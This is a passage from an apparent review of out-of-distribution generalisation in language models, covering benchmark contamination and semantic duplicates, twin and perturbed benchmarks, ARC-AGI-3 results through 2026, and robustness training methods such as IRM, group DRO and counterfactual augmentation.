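They then fine-tuned two models on 30,000 problems from MetaMathQA and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama2-7B scored 39.1% when the training data included written solutions and 8.2% when it gave only the answers. Qwen2.5-3B, which scored 64.4% before any fine-tuning, rose to 79.2% with written solutions and fell to 19.4% with answers alone. Choosing training problems that differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of answer changed the scores by less than 3 percentage points.

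This is weaker evidence for the theorem than Atom-Task. As Liang and colleagues say, the two collections belong to the same family, so the shift is mild. Nobody has checked which individual steps the models had practised. The next section covers altered versions of such problems, which are a harder test.

### When the steps themselves are new

The two papers' results are compatible, although their conclusions sound opposed. A step that looks familiar on its own can still be new to the model, because the model's input also includes everything before that step. In the F2 F2 test, the training data had included F2 as a second operation only after F1. It had never included either operation on its own, so nothing in it taught the models to ignore what came before. In Atom-Task, single-step examples or varied chains did teach this, and each written step listed the operations still to come.

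The Atom-Task results also show signs of the failure that Zhao and colleagues describe. If the model trained on single steps made mistakes at a constant rate per step, its 91.8% on three-step tasks would imply about 77% on nine-step ones, but it scored 22.3%. The individual steps must have become less reliable in longer tasks, probably because the lists of operations, and sometimes the strings, were longer than any in training. The theorem's extra terms cover this case.

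Conversely, the models in the letter task started generalising to the unseen operations once examples of them made up only about 0.015% of the data. In both experiments, then, models can combine familiar steps if they keep track of their state, but fail when the steps themselves differ from those in training.

Other work points to the same two conditions. According to *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026), Dziri and colleagues found in 2023 that transformers reproduced memorised pieces of a computation and failed catastrophically on deeper computations, and Hou and colleagues later linked such failures to the amount of state a model has to track. For a model trained on much of the web, the second condition is easier to check, because anyone can read what the model writes, while finding out which steps are familiar requires its training data.

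## What counts as new to a model trained on much of the web?

A question is new to a language model if the model's training data don't answer it in any wording. Anyone who has the 10,000 reviews used to fine-tune a classifier can check whether a test review is new. But nobody can read the trillions of tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining text, and most developers keep their pretraining text secret.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data. It can raise a model's score on that test without making the model better at anything else.

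### What a search for copies misses

Developers usually look for contamination by searching for shared runs of words. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a typical search. A program looks for any run of eight tokens that a training document shares with a test item, extends the match as far as it goes, and removes documents with a high overlap score. The developers found little contamination, but they acknowledge that this search can't find paraphrased or translated test items. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes that fragments of solutions, discussions of the questions and synthetic data can also remain after exact copies are removed.

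In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much remains by looking for "semantic duplicates", training items that are worded differently from a test item but could teach a model to solve it. For example, one test item asks for a program that flattens a nested list, and a training document contains a different program for the same job. The researchers searched all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning, preference and RL data and a random 1% of its pretraining data, using vector similarity to find candidate pairs and a language model to judge them.

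Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of a set of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. Olmo 3's RL data also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which its developers had reported results. (They have since fixed the error.)

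If a search of the pretraining data doesn't find a test item, that is only weak evidence that the item is new to the model. If the item had ten duplicates in the pretraining data, a random 1% sample would include at least one of them only about 10% of the time.

To test how such duplicates affect a score, Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories, into two halves. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on versions of one half, with worked solutions, and tested it on the other. They used True Detective, another set of mystery stories, as a control.

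| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy on the other half of MuSR | Accuracy on True Detective |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| Exact copies of one half | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Semantic duplicates of one half | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| The most similar texts in Olmo 3's data that were not duplicates | 65.3–68.6% | 25.1–26.7% |

The model improved by about 20 points on problems it had not trained on, so it had not simply memorised answers. But the improvement didn't carry over to True Detective. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation. Some of the improvement may come from learning the format of MuSR questions and how to lay out the reasoning, which the merely similar texts would not have taught.

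The control is weak because guessing scores about 24% on True Detective, and a small gain would be hard to detect in a model that can barely do the task. The pattern also varied by benchmark. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, while duplicates of MBPP problems also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

In a more realistic experiment, the researchers mixed the duplicates into ordinary fine-tuning data at a rate they had estimated from Olmo 3's data, 4 per 10,000 examples for each duplicated item. Accuracy on the other half of MuSR ended 10 to 11 points higher than after clean fine-tuning, for Olmo 3 and for two Qwen models. For Olmo 3, however, more than half of the difference came from the model fine-tuned on clean data getting worse late in training.

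Contamination can turn a whole benchmark into in-distribution data, including the items that never leaked. Spiesberger and colleagues consider the objection that this may not matter, since a developer could aim to bring every common task into the training distribution. They accept this goal as legitimate, but argue that developers should then say openly that their tests no longer meet the assumptions of empirical risk minimisation.

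### Newly written questions of the same kind

Researchers who can't inspect the training data can write new test items. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems from 2021, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write a matching set, GSM1k, without help from any language model, and kept it private.

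The comparison only works if GSM1k is as hard as GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers, and kept 1,205 of 2,108 draft problems. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Other people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, so GSM1k was, if anything, slightly easier.

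Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. On tests of this size, two scores near 80% can differ by about 3 points by chance, so a consistent pattern is more convincing than any single drop. The Phi and Mistral families show such a pattern, with lower scores on GSM1k in almost every size and version. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K problems also tended to lose more (a rank correlation of 0.6), which suggests partial memorisation.

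The leading models of 2024 lost little or nothing. Either their developers had filtered the data better, or the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and it seems unlikely that Mistral cleaned the data for that model alone. Even the overfitted models had learned something general. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

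A twin benchmark is designed to come from the same distribution as the original, so it tests whether a score depends on familiar items but is little help in measuring performance under a shift. It also can't detect the effect that Spiesberger and colleagues describe. If training on thousands of problems in the style of GSM8K makes a model better at all problems in that style, its score on GSM1k, the twin of GSM8K, will rise too.

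### New names and numbers in old questions

An easier method is to turn existing questions into templates. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues made templates from 100 GSM8K problems and filled each with new names and numbers 50 times. Most models' average scores were lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. GPT-4o's average was within half a percentage point of its original score.

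Mirzadeh and colleagues also stressed how much scores varied between versions. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores, for example, were more than 12 points apart, but chance could explain a gap of that size. If a model has an 80% probability of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores typically differ by about 18 points.

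The largest drops came from adding an irrelevant remark. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and "five of them were a bit smaller than average". Many models subtracted the five. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from about 95% to about 63% on such problems, and that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell to about 77%. School problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so using every number is a good shortcut for solving them. Jia and Liang exposed the same weakness in reading systems in 2017 by adding an extra sentence to the text.

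*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) compared logical errors on original GSM8K questions and on versions with slightly altered numbers. The gap was 6 points for Gemma 2 2B, about 1 point for GPT-4o and −2 points for two other small models. The negative gaps suggest that differences of a point or two mean little.

Rewording a question can also change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to memory. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models often answer a question correctly but fail on a paraphrase, and also often do the reverse. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering any wording of a question correctly, independently of its other answers. On 100 questions, it gets about 80 right. After rewording, it misses about 16 of those 80 but gets about 16 of the other 20 right. Its accuracy hasn't changed, but a researcher who looked only at the 16 losses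 might conclude that it had memorised the original wording. Comparing total accuracy on each version is fairer.

### Familiar tasks under changed rules

Changing the numbers in a problem leaves the method of solution familiar. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the method. They gave GPT-4 and three other models 11 tasks, each in its usual form and again under an unusual rule. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9, where the digits stop at 8. In other tasks, a programming language counted list positions from one instead of zero, or knights and bishops swapped starting positions in chess.

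All the models did considerably worse under the changed rules, though often better than guessing. Simple control questions checked whether they had understood the new rule, so misunderstanding was unlikely to explain the whole drop. This is a covariate shift because the prompt states the rule, so the correct answer to a given question stays the same and only the frequency of such questions changes. The answer to "27 + 62 in base 9" is always 100, but the question rarely appears in text.

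A drop like this doesn't prove that a model recites its answers. People who know what base 9 is are also slower and less accurate in it, because they have had less practice. The results do show that practice mattered, since GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11.

### Accuracy and frequency in the training text

If practice matters, a model should be more accurate on things that occur more often in its training text. Razeghi and colleagues tested this in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), using models trained on a public corpus called the Pile. They counted how often each number occurred in the corpus and compared the counts with the models' accuracy on arithmetic with that number. In some tasks, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of numbers than for the least frequent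 tenth. Common numbers may also be easier to calculate with, but a model that had learned multiplication as a general procedure would not show nearly so large a gap.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found a similar effect in GPT-4. In one task, GPT-4 had to decode a message in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded message was a likely piece of English and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the procedure is the same for both. GPT-4's training data are secret, so the researchers used a smaller model to estimate how likely each message was.

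It makes sense for a decoder that makes mistakes to favour likely sentences, just as it made sense to guess that "It's okay" was positive when most reviews were. But this causes errors when the true message is unusual. A 2024 follow-up by the same group found that o1-preview was much better than earlier models at rare versions of common tasks, but still did better when the answer was probable text.

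These findings make "new" a matter of degree. A number that occurs ten times in a corpus is within the support of the training distribution, yet a model may handle it almost as badly as one outside it.

### A corpus that researchers control

*At the Edge of Understanding* trained a small model on TinyStories, which should contain no typing errors, so text with typos should be new to the model. To look for signs of this novelty inside the network, the paper used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features out of 4,096. Text with more typos activated more features. When every word had a typo, the number of active features at one layer was nearly 30% higher than for clean text.

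This suggests a way to recognise unfamiliar input without searching the corpus. The researchers scored each input by both how badly the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activity and how strongly the input activates features that are rare in the autoencoder's training data. When they fine-tuned the small model on text with typos, the highest-scoring examples helped most. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have.

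The researchers also tested larger models by putting typos into MMLU exam questions. With errors in 5% of the words, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, GPT-4o mini from 82.1% to 74.9%, and GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, from 91.3% to 86.5%. These drops are harder to attribute to novelty, since the web is full of typos. They are also oddly out of proportion to the number of typos. GPT-4o mini lost 7.3 points with errors in 5% of words and only 6.1 more when the share rose to 75%.

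### Games designed to be unfamiliar

Benchmark designers can invent new tasks instead of searching for what a model has seen. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes one such benchmark, a set of small computer games released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games use no words or cultural symbols, and the designers avoided similarities to existing video games.

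The benchmark's developers also checked that the games differed from one another. If a single program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too alike. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The other 110 are private and deliberately out-of-distribution relative to the public ones. Ten people tried each game, and at least two had to finish it without training.

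To score a completed level, the test divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the model needed, then squares the result. A model that takes five times as many actions as the human gets 4%, and the official test stops it at that point. Later levels count for more, so finishing only the first of five levels is worth at most 6.7% of a game. The best score at launch, 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, is equivalent to finishing the first level efficiently in about 4 of 55 games and scoring nothing else.

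By November, models had solved ARC-AGI-3. In the table below, the July figure comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and the September figures come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize). TecStudio (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3*, reported the first score of 100%. The two November scores on the standard setup come from *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both Mowshowitz, 2026).

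| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

### What the rise on ARC-AGI-3 shows

Some of the early failure came from how the test was run. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes after each move. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed a threefold rise in GPT-5.6 Sol's score to these two changes. With low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% in the standard setup and 98.0% in the adapted one, so the standard score depends heavily on how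 well a model takes notes.

The setup can't explain the whole gap between Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Sol scored 7.8% on private games and 13.3% on public ones, so even tripling its score would give about 40% at most. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% with the same two settings less than six weeks later.

Another possible cause is that developers had known the format since March. They could have generated and trained on many similar games, which would bring the private games closer to the training distribution even if developers never saw any of them. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. Those benchmarks used grids of coloured cells, with each colour stored as a number. While solving one of the puzzles, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly wrote that 3 stood for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt didn't name the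 benchmark or explain the colours.

There is no comparable evidence for the general-purpose models on ARC-AGI-3, but the foundation's own competition shows that a system built for this benchmark can score about 70%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56% with a system that can run offline. That is between the standard scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, though on a different set of private games. A general-purpose model's score alone therefore doesn't show how much it owes to similar preparation.

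Scores on the public games are much weaker evidence of generalisation. The foundation released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human solutions. Zeng and colleagues reached 99% on the public games without changing any model's parameters, by having a model write each game's rules as a program and test them. They reran games with low scores on a stronger model and kept the better result. The foundation had earlier tested Opus 4.6 with a setup that researchers had designed around three public games. The setup raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game but left it at 0% on another.

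Even a thoroughly prepared model has to work out the rules of each private game as it plays. GPT-6 Astra did this in fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which recall of other games can't explain. This is strong evidence that the best models can learn new rules within a familiar format, but weaker evidence that they can do so in unfamiliar ones. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, a generally sceptical commentary, Marcus (2026) calls the robustness of this ability the key open question. ARC Prize itself points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world.

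A model's score on the day a benchmark appears, before any developer can prepare for it, is the cleanest test of how the model handles an unfamiliar format. But as OpenAI's experience shows, that score can also be low because nobody has yet found a suitable setup.

### Problems that nobody had solved

With an open mathematical problem, there is no need to search the training data for copies, since no document can contain a proof that doesn't exist yet. When discussing GPT-5.6 Sol's very low score on ARC-AGI-3 in July, OpenAI pointed out that the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture. This long-standing conjecture is about networks of points joined by links. If a network stays connected whenever a single link is removed, the conjecture is that one can choose closed loops that together use every link exactly twice. In November, Mowshowitz reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had solved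 two open problems in theoretical physics.

GPT-5.6 Sol cannot have recalled any of these solutions from its training data. It may have known many of the techniques from existing papers, as a human mathematician would, but combining them in a new way is a form of generalisation.

Commentators are less impressed by how the models handle loosely defined work. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wants. In September, Marcus expected GPT-6 Astra to do best where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended, real-world tasks. Mowshowitz's claim is one user's impression and Marcus's is a prediction, so both are weaker evidence than a measurement.

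Part of the explanation may be that a machine can check a proof but not a research report. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a correct proof on each independent attempt. Over 1,000 attempts, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one, which the checker will recognise. If the model has the same chance of producing an excellent research plan, a user who reads only its first attempt will almost never see one. A solved problem therefore shows that a model can produce something new, but doesn't show how often it does.

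The ARC Prize Foundation argued in March that reasoning models can automate work in fields that their training covers well and that give exact feedback. Mathematics meets both conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's results fit this view. The model could solve an open mathematical problem but scored below 8% on games that people can finish without training. GPT-6 Astra's success on the same games two months later suggests that the range of tasks models can handle is growing quickly.

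A model can do poorly on open-ended work for reasons other than a lack of new ideas, such as misinterpreting the request. Reusing an existing idea is also often the right way to do a task. Testing whether models produce new ideas when a task calls for them would require comparing their proposals with everything already published, where an old idea in new words is as hard to find as a paraphrased test question.

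## Which training methods improve out-of-distribution performance?

Training methods for out-of-distribution generalisation differ in what they assume stays fixed and in what data they need from the new distribution. According to Tamang and colleagues, transfer learning uses labelled examples from the new distribution, domain adaptation uses unlabelled ones, and domain generalisation uses none. The baseline for all these methods is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which for a pretrained language model means ordinary fine-tuning.

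### Importance weighting: the old and new data overlap

Importance weighting is a method for covariate shift. It gives more weight to the training examples that are more common in the new data. If P is the training distribution and Q the new one, training minimises

(1/n) · [w(x₁) · ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + w(xₙ) · ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)], with w(x) = Q(x)/P(x).

Estimating the weights requires only unlabelled text from both distributions. Suppose 90% of the training reviews are short and 10% are long, while the new reviews are half short and half long. Short reviews then get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and long ones get 0.5/0.1, or 5. If a model errs on 5% of short reviews and 25% of long ones, its ordinary error rate on the training reviews is 7%, but its weighted error rate is 15%, the same as its error rate on the new reviews.

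The correction makes the estimate less precise because a few examples get large weights. The average squared weight here is 2.78, so 10,000 weighted training reviews give about as much precision as 3,600 unweighted ones. If the training data had no long reviews at all, no weighting could make up for their absence. The method therefore assumes overlap, meaning that any text that can occur in the new data could also have occurred in the training data.

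### Invariant risk minimisation: one predictor is best everywhere

Random splitting mixes data from different sources, which discards information about how the sources differ. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes treating each source as a separate "environment" and using the differences between them to identify shortcuts.

Suppose the sentence pairs in the worked example came from two websites. The negation shortcut agrees with the label for 95% of pairs on the first site and 90% on the second, while comparing meanings gives the right label for 85% on both. A negation word then makes the odds of a contradiction 19 to 1 on the first site and 9 to 1 on the second. An apparent conflict in meaning makes the odds 5.7 to 1 on both, so only the meaning-based feature has a stable link to the label.

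Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features Φ on which one final classifier w is the best choice in every environment e:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), where w must minimise Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) in each environment separately.

This is hard to solve directly, so the practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

minimise Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(c · f) at c = 1)²].

Here c is a number that multiplies the model's output. If scaling the outputs up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, the slope there is not zero, which adds a penalty. A model that uses only negation should be more confident on the first website than on the second, so the penalty can't be zero on both. The parameter λ sets the penalty's weight.

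Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimisation (IRM) on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task was to tell low digits from high ones, but they flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a model using shape alone could reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour matched the label for 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% on the test, while IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A model trained on greyscale images reached 73.0% on the test.

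The theoretical guarantee is much narrower, covering only linear models trained on environments that differ in enough ways. For data with 100 dimensions and a representation that keeps 50 of them, the theorem requires more than 52 environments. Two were enough for Colored MNIST, but Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar guarantee for nonlinear models such as neural networks.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation: the groups are known

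If researchers already suspect a shortcut, they can divide the training data into groups by label and shortcut, such as contradictions without a negation word. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) then minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

minimise over f: max over g of R̂_g(f),

where R̂_g is the average loss on the training examples in group g. The assumption is that the new data will contain the same groups in different proportions. The average loss on any such mixture can't exceed the loss of the worst group. In the worked example, the shortcut rule is always right in two of the four groups and always wrong in the other two, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. The meaning-based rule scores 85% in every group, and group DRO would select it.

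Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested group distributionally robust optimisation on BERT. The algorithm repeatedly raises the weight of the groups with the highest current loss, then updates the model using those weights. They divided 206,175 training pairs from MNLI into six groups by label and by whether a negation word was present. The smallest group, entailments with a negation word, had only 1,521 pairs.

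At first, group DRO barely helped BERT, with a worst-group test accuracy of 66.4% compared with 65.7% for ERM. BERT had learned the training data so thoroughly that it got 99% of even the worst group right, which left almost no loss to reweight. Importance weighting has the same problem in large networks, because a loss near zero stays near zero after weighting. Stopping training early, before the model had memorised the exceptions, changed the results.

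| Training method on MNLI | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.8% | 66.4% |
| Importance weighting, with all groups counting equally | 81.2% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11.3 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points. Equal weighting didn't help, even though it made each example in the smallest group count about 23 times as much as under ERM. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the model concentrated on that group at the expense of others. On two image datasets, equal weighting came much closer to group DRO, and both were far better than ERM.

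### Counterfactual examples: editors change only what matters

Changing the training data can also stop a model from relying on a shortcut. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowdworkers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. For example, an editor changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 to 8.

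Training then minimises the ordinary average loss over both versions:

(1/2n) · Σᵢ [ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + ℓ(f(xᵢ′), yᵢ′)],

where xᵢ′ is the edited review and yᵢ′ its new label. Any word that the editors leave alone now appears once with each label, so it no longer predicts either. In the original reviews, "horror" went with negative labels and "romantic" with positive ones. Combining the two versions removed both associations.

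One experiment compared BERT fine-tuned on 1,707 reviews and their edited versions with BERT fine-tuned on the same total number of unedited reviews.

| Test data | Unedited reviews only | Original and edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews (ID) | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Amazon product reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |
| Tweets | 79.3% | 82.9% |

Training on the edited data improved performance in 14 of 15 comparisons across five types of model and three new kinds of text. It also reduced the hypothesis-only shortcut in natural language inference. A model that saw only the hypotheses scored 60.2% after training on ordinary SNLI pairs, but 44.0% when the training data included edited pairs.

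Comparing training sets of equal size does not account for the cost of editing. Each edited review took about five minutes and cost 65 cents, while IMDb already had thousands of other labelled reviews. Kaushik and colleagues did not report how a model trained on all 19,000 available originals would do on tweets or Amazon reviews. The method also depends on the editors' choices, and two people who edited the same review often changed different words. By 2025, researchers were using language models to write such edits, as in the ELECTRA-Small experiment described earlier. Matton and colleagues' method applies the same idea without retraining, by averaging predictions over versions of a test example.

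### Comparisons with plain ERM

A new method can look better than ERM because its inventors spent more effort tuning it or compared it with a weak baseline. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed to remove such differences. The study used it to compare nine algorithms on seven image datasets, training each algorithm on all but one of a dataset's environments and testing it on the remaining one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

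No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point, however the researchers chose the settings. Their version of ERM also beat earlier published results for more specialised methods. On Office-Home, for instance, it scored 67.5%, compared with 65.5% for the best earlier method. The researchers attribute this to a larger pretrained network, varied distortions of the training images and careful tuning, all of which are also standard ways to improve ID accuracy.

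For language, Yuan and colleagues ran a similar comparison on BOSS, but with five different methods. None of the five belongs to the families described above:

- EDA makes small random edits to the training text.
- FreeLB adds small disturbances to the word representations, chosen to make the task harder.
- Focal loss gives more weight to examples the model is unsure of.
- Label smoothing discourages extreme confidence.
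- The ensemble method trains the model alongside a deliberately biased one, which is meant to absorb the shortcuts.

FreeLB was the most effective method on BOSS. It beat ordinary fine-tuning on 9 of the 15 OOD test sets, but its average gain over all 15 was only 0.9 points. The ensemble method lowered scores on every dataset except one. EDA reduced accuracy on MNLI itself from 89.4% to 65.6%, probably because random edits often change whether one sentence follows from another. These results don't cover group DRO or counterfactual editing.

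### Tuning without target data

Most of these methods have settings to choose, such as λ in IRM or when to stop training. Researchers normally choose the settings that score best on held-out data, but these can be the wrong settings under distribution shift.

In the worked example, a small λ would give the shortcut rule and a large λ the meaning-based one. The shortcut rule scores higher on held-out data, so a researcher who selects by that score would choose the small λ, which effectively switches the method off. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a domain generalisation method is incomplete until it specifies how to choose its settings, and they compared three ways of choosing them.

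| Data used to choose the settings | ERM, average of 7 datasets | IRM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Data from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

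IRM's large lead on Colored MNIST appears only when the settings are chosen on data from the test environment. That dataset also accounts for IRM's small overall lead in the bottom row. On the other six datasets, with settings chosen the same way, IRM averaged 1.8 points below ERM. The Colored MNIST scores differ from the original paper's because they average over tests on each of the three environments.

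*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) argues that shortcuts in the validation data lead researchers to choose poor settings, so DomainBed may understate what many methods can do. This explains the Colored MNIST result well, but not why no method had a clear advantage over ERM on average even with settings tuned on the test environment.

A stronger defence of group DRO is that DomainBed violated the method's assumption that test data are a mixture of the training groups. DomainBed used whole environments as groups, such as photographs and cartoons, and tested on an environment missing from training. Sagawa and colleagues defined their groups by a known shortcut and tested on the same groups, and worst-group accuracy rose considerably. They chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so they needed group labels for that data as well as the training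 data. Salaudeen and colleagues' finding that many OOD benchmarks don't penalise shortcuts also supports this defence.

A few labelled examples from the new distribution can help with tuning. Hoeffding's inequality, corrected for 20 candidate models, gives a margin of error of about 18 percentage points with 100 labelled examples and 6 with 1,000. This would be enough to tell the shortcut rule from the meaning-based rule in the worked example, but not to separate methods that differ by one point. The labelled examples can also be used for training, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that collecting labelled cartoons is the easiest way to build a cartoon classifier.

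### Broad pretraining

Pretraining relies on a weaker assumption than the methods above, that a large and varied corpus will already contain text like the new data, or at least evidence against the shortcut. Experiments by Kaushik and colleagues show how much pretraining can matter. They trained several models on the same 1,707 unedited film reviews and tested them on reviews that crowdworkers had edited to reverse the label. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 80.0% on ordinary reviews to 51.0% on edited ones, and that of a recurrent network without pretraining fell from 79.3% to 55.7%. The accuracy of BERT, which is pretrained, fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%.

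*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) similarly found that pretrained transformers lost much less accuracy under shift than earlier kinds of model. More varied pretraining data could help further, but larger models were not always more robust. The more recent comparison by Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that the pretraining corpus mattered much more than the architecture.

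Pretraining does not prevent a model from learning shortcuts during fine-tuning. In natural language inference, BERT fine-tuned on about 1,700 SNLI pairs scored 72.2% on unedited pairs but only 39.7% on pairs with an edited premise, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three answers.

### Changing the pretrained model less

Fine-tuning can destroy some of the robustness that a model gains from pretraining. Kumar et al. (2022) explain how in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. Fine-tuning usually adds a randomly initialised final layer. The first updates change the pretrained features to suit this random layer, but mainly for inputs like those in the fine-tuning data. Features for other inputs change less, so they do not fit the trained final layer.

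On ten image distribution shifts, full fine-tuning was on average 2% more accurate in distribution than training only the final layer, but 7% less accurate out of distribution. Kumar and colleagues propose training the final layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network. The final layer then already suits the features when full fine-tuning begins, so the features change less. Compared with full fine-tuning alone, this method improved accuracy by 1% in distribution and 10% out of distribution.

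Another method averages the parameters of the model before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − a) · θ_before + a · θ_after, with a between 0 and 1.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found that averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning improved OOD accuracy in models that link images with text, while keeping high accuracy on the fine-tuning task. The method requires a model that can already do the task before fine-tuning, which was unusual for language models in 2019 but is normal now.

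The evidence for language models is less direct. Yuan and colleagues varied how many parameters they trained, and for most tasks the resulting models fell on the same line when out-of-distribution scores were plotted against in-distribution scores. Training fewer parameters may therefore not be enough to make a language model more robust than its in-distribution score predicts.

### Examples in the prompt

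In-context learning leaves the pretrained model unchanged. Yuan and colleagues gave several models solved examples from each task's ID dataset and compared these models with small models fine-tuned on the whole dataset. The table shows the results for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022.

| Task | Fine-tuned small model, ID | Prompted model, ID | Fine-tuned small model, OOD average | Prompted model, OOD average |
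|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 90.9 | 84.6 | 57.5 | 73.7 |
| Toxicity detection | 87.2 | 78.2 | 63.4 | 68.3 |
| Natural language inference | 89.4 | 71.2 | 45.5 | 53.2 |
| Named entity recognition | 79.9 | 48.6 | 54.2 | 48.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 93.1 | 82.3 | 50.8 | 60.6 |

The fine-tuned models scored higher on every in-distribution dataset, but the prompted model had the higher out-of-distribution average in four of the five tasks. The exception was named entity recognition, which has strict rules about what to mark and how to write the answer.

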